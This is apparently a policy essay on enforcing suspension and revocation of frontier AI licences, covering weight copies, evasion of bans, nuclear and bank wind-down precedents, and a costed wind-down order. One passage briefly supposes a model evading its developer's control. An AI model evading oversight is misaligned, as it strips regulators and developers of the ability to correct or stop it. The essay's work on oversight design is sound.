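Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on Monday and the secretary serves an order on Wednesday. The developer must take down its files. A website that knows of the order and continues to offer the developer's upload is probably bound too, because it is helping the developer distribute the model. But a hospital that downloaded the weights on Tuesday has no connection with the developer, so it can keep running the model. A stranger who posts a second copy on another website isn't bound either, unless the developer is involved. A competitor that has trained its own model on the original model's answers also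 isn't bound.

Section 8 applies only to frontier developers, so the secretary cannot use it to serve separate orders on these people. The hospital, for example, has not trained any models.

A start-up that fine-tunes the downloaded weights is a harder case. For an altered model, the bill counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in the alteration. The government could therefore argue that the start-up has trained a frontier model, while the start-up would reply that it used only a tiny fraction of the 10²⁶ operations itself. Even if the government won, it could hardly serve and defend thousands of such orders.

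Congress could extend the orders to anyone in the United States who knowingly offers a suspended model to others. That would deal with the second website. A ban on merely possessing the weights would be much harder to enforce and would invite a First Amendment challenge. Neither measure would remove copies held abroad. The authority therefore has to decide before publication whether a model is too dangerous to publish, which is the best argument for requiring a licence to release weights.

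Section 8 also has a gap for weights that nobody is using. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers how a developer stores a model, but the secretary can suspend or restrict only the model's development, deployment and internal use. The secretary can allow a model to run on condition that its weights are secure, but once the developer has stopped using the model altogether, there is no activity left to restrict.

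Other parts of the bill require a large developer to have and follow a plan for protecting unpublished weights. But a company that had closed could eventually fall below the revenue and spending thresholds for a large developer, and no longer have that duty while it still held the weights.

### What people do after a ban

People who are clearly bound by an order may still ignore it. American estimates commonly suggest that as many as three-quarters of suspended drivers continue to drive, although many drive less often or more carefully. For *Observational study of the extent of driving while suspended for alcohol impaired driving* (McCartt, Geary and Berning, 2003), observers secretly watched first-time offenders with suspended licences. Among those seen travelling, 88% drove in Milwaukee, compared with 36% in Bergen County, New Jersey, where the penalties for getting caught were tougher.

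From January 1995, a California law let police impound a car for 30 days if they caught a suspended or unlicensed driver at the wheel. *An evaluation of the specific deterrent effects of vehicle impoundment on suspended, revoked, and unlicensed drivers in California* (DeYoung, 1999) compared drivers whose cars were impounded in 1995 with similar drivers caught in 1994, before the law took effect. The study followed both groups for a year and adjusted for differences between them.

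| In the following year | First offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions for driving while suspended or unlicensed | 23.8% fewer | 34.2% fewer |
| All traffic convictions | 18.1% fewer | 22.3% fewer |
| Crashes | 24.7% fewer | 37.6% fewer |

Some of the difference may have other causes, because the authorities did not impound cars at random. The effect was also far from complete, as one would expect when drivers can borrow another car. In a later study, DeYoung found no convincing evidence that the law deterred suspended drivers in general, so impoundment seems to have worked mainly on the people who had lost a car.

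If an authority doubts that an AI developer will obey, it could restrict the developer's computing power, much as it might take away a driver's car. It could order cloud partners to withhold chips, or put an inspector in the developer's data centre. The developer could look for chips elsewhere, as a driver might look for another car, but it needs so many that few suppliers could provide them unnoticed. Restricting computing power should therefore work better against a frontier developer than taking the car does against a driver. It would hardly affect someone running a small open-weight model on a few machines.

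Users can also cause a ban on a hosted model to fail. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, with immediate effect. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept it available elsewhere. It restored access in Italy on 28 April, after making changes to satisfy the authority.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italians responded to the ban. They compared the hourly output of software developers in Italy and other European countries, using more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing site. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. They also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries, chosen to resemble Italy before the ban. Italians' Google searches and their use of Tor, a network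 that hides a user's location, pointed to a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass the block.

The 50% figure needs caution because a later version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found a different pattern among more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that users looked for ways round the block is more useful for enforcement than either estimate of lost output.

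Italy's block was easy to avoid because users only had to appear to be outside Italy. As the R Street Institute points out, commercial software can disguise a user's location, and an American could pass a model's answers to a foreigner. Neither method would have worked against the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, because there was no open service left to reach. A government that wants to stop a foreign company's hosted model completely therefore needs the cooperation of the company or its home government.

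### Duties that outlast the permission

An authority that revokes a developer's licence also needs to ensure that someone guards the model weights, answers customers and keeps the evidence. Nuclear power and banking both have rules for dangerous or essential businesses that have lost permission to operate as before.

An American nuclear operator that closes a reactor for good must certify this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Once it has also certified that it has removed the fuel, it may no longer run the reactor. But its licence remains in force, even past the expiry date, until the NRC gives written notice that the licence has ended. Until then the operator must look after the spent fuel and clean up the site, normally within 60 years of closing. It must set money aside for this in advance and report to the NRC on whether the fund is sufficient.

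Under the Atomic Energy Act, if the NRC revokes the licence of a plant that the public still needs, it can have the plant taken over and run for as long as necessary, with compensation for the owner.

When a bank fails, the government replaces its managers. The authority that chartered the bank usually closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, which gives the agency control of the bank's property and records. The FDIC often sells the business to a healthy bank over a weekend. If it can't find a buyer in time, it can set up a temporary bridge bank to keep serving customers.

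California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. The FDIC had a bridge bank running by Monday, and First Citizens agreed to buy most of the business about two weeks later. Other banks pay for such rescues through their insurance premiums, and the FDIC charged many of them extra to recover the cost of protecting Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors. The largest American banks must write plans for their own failure while they are still healthy.

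The choice between these approaches should depend on why the AI developer lost its licence. If it gave up because it could not make its models safe, the nuclear approach, in which the same people keep guarding the weights, would work. If its managers hid dangerous test results, a court should appoint an outside administrator to take charge of the weights in their place.

Finding an administrator would be difficult. The FDIC has experienced staff and a long list of possible buyers, whereas few people outside the leading developers know how to run a frontier model. A competitor would have the skills but would gain access to its rival's secrets. It might be better to appoint an independent administrator to direct the company's existing engineers, with help from its cloud partner. The company's verifier could check the administrator's work but would be a poor choice for the role, since its earlier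 reports might be under investigation.

### A wind-down order for an AI developer

A licensing law could require every developer to agree a wind-down plan before receiving a licence. If a judge revoked the licence, the plan would become an order, adjusted to the danger. The table gives one version.

| Duty | Deadline | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training and close the models to everyone except approved users | The first day | When the company receives a new licence |
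| List every known copy of the weights and who can reach it | Two days | When the regulator has accounted for every copy on the list |
| Lock up the weights and delete unnecessary copies | One week | When the appeal is over and the remaining copies are deleted or safely transferred |
| Keep named security and monitoring staff | The first day | When the company holds no usable weights |
| Move hospitals and other dependent users to another model | 30 days for most, up to six months for the hardest cases | When the users have moved |
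| Report to the regulator | Daily at first, then weekly and monthly | When the regulator releases the company in writing |

The company should keep at least one copy of each model until any appeal has ended, because investigators may need to test it and the company may win the appeal. That copy could be encrypted and stored offline, with the administrator holding one key and the court another. The order should also forbid the company from selling or lending the weights without approval, since they may be the most valuable thing it still owns.

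Security staff will start looking for other jobs as soon as revocation seems likely, which is also when a thief has the best chance of success. The plan should therefore identify the essential posts and promise a bonus to people who stay until the regulator releases them. It should also list the AI systems that may keep running. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and it already uses automated systems to investigate suspicious behaviour. An order that stopped every model in the company might also disable its security.

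The transition period for customers should be as limited as possible. If the authority revokes a licence because managers hid a model's ability to break into computer networks, it could let a hospital keep using the model to summarise patients' notes for a while, behind a filter that blocks programming requests, while everyone else loses access immediately. If the model has been evading its developer's control, even the hospital's access may be too dangerous. The developer would then have to offer an older model or help the hospital move to a competitor overnight.

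DoorDash's experience suggests setting a short deadline for most customers and allowing extensions for the rest. A customer asking for more time should have to show what it has done to switch suppliers. Otherwise the developer could encourage its customers to delay, hoping the authority would give up. Hospitals could reduce their need for extensions by testing a second supplier's model in advance, and the developer's plan should identify the customers for whom such testing matters.

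The order must also specify who pays, because a developer without a licence may soon have no income. The table uses invented figures for a large developer.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for dependent users | 90 days | $100 million |
| Monitoring those models | 20% of the running cost | $20 million |
| Security, monitoring and support staff | 150 people for 90 days at $600,000 a year | $22 million |
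| Guarding the stored weights during appeals | 30 people for two years at the same pay | $36 million |
| Total | | $178 million |

The 20% is based on OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing its research monitoring needs, which the company says varies substantially. The total is slightly less than one day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. A developer of that size could easily set the money aside while still trading, as nuclear operators do. For a small company, the regulator should base the amount on how many users depend on it and how dangerous its models are, because a fixed sum of $178 million would keep most newcomers out.

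An outside trustee should hold the fund so that the developer's creditors can't take it. If the money runs out, the other licensed developers could share the remaining cost through a levy, as banks do. They would object to paying for a competitor's misconduct, but the alternatives are to charge taxpayers or leave the weights unguarded.

Bankruptcy would not necessarily end the company's duties. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. The property in that case included oil contaminated with toxic chemicals. A court might apply the same principle to dangerous weights, but only if some law already required the company to guard them, which is another reason to put that duty in the statute.

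### Keeping a hold on the company

Critics of revocation can object that it removes the regulator's control over a company when the regulator needs it most. Inspections, reports and security rules are usually conditions of the licence, so revoking it may end them while the company still holds extremely dangerous files. The regulator also loses its best threat, revocation itself. A suspended developer has a reason to cooperate because it wants its licence back, but the managers of a developer whose licence has been revoked may see no reason to.

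If revocation took full effect on one day, the developer's duties would end along with its permission to operate. The nuclear rules avoid this problem by ending permission to run the reactor long before they end the operator's duties. An AI law could do the same by attaching the duties to possession of the weights. Anyone holding unpublished weights of a model above a certain capability would have to protect them and admit inspectors, whether or not they had a licence to use the model. This would also cover a buyer or creditor who ended up with the weights after the company closed.

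Managers would still need a reason to obey. If the company properly completed the wind-down, the regulator could return what was left of the wind-down fund. It could also take cooperation into account if the company applied for a new licence. Fines and prison would matter more to managers who don't expect to work in AI again. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties would apply only to breaches of an emergency order, so a licensing law would need its own penalties for breaching a wind-down order.

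Angry managers could defeat these measures by publishing the weights as soon as they learn that they might lose the licence. The authority should therefore secure the weights before it begins revocation proceedings. It could ask a judge for a temporary order without telling the company first, as the US labor secretary can when workers are in imminent danger. It could then send in inspectors, with the cloud partner's help. The company would keep its weights but could not copy or publish them before its hearing, which would take place within days.

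Such an order would be intrusive, and a hostile official could misuse it to disrupt a company that had done nothing wrong. The judge should require evidence that the managers might move or release the weights, such as a threat or an earlier breach of an order. For most developers, an ordinary suspension with an inspector on site should be enough until the court decides whether to revoke.
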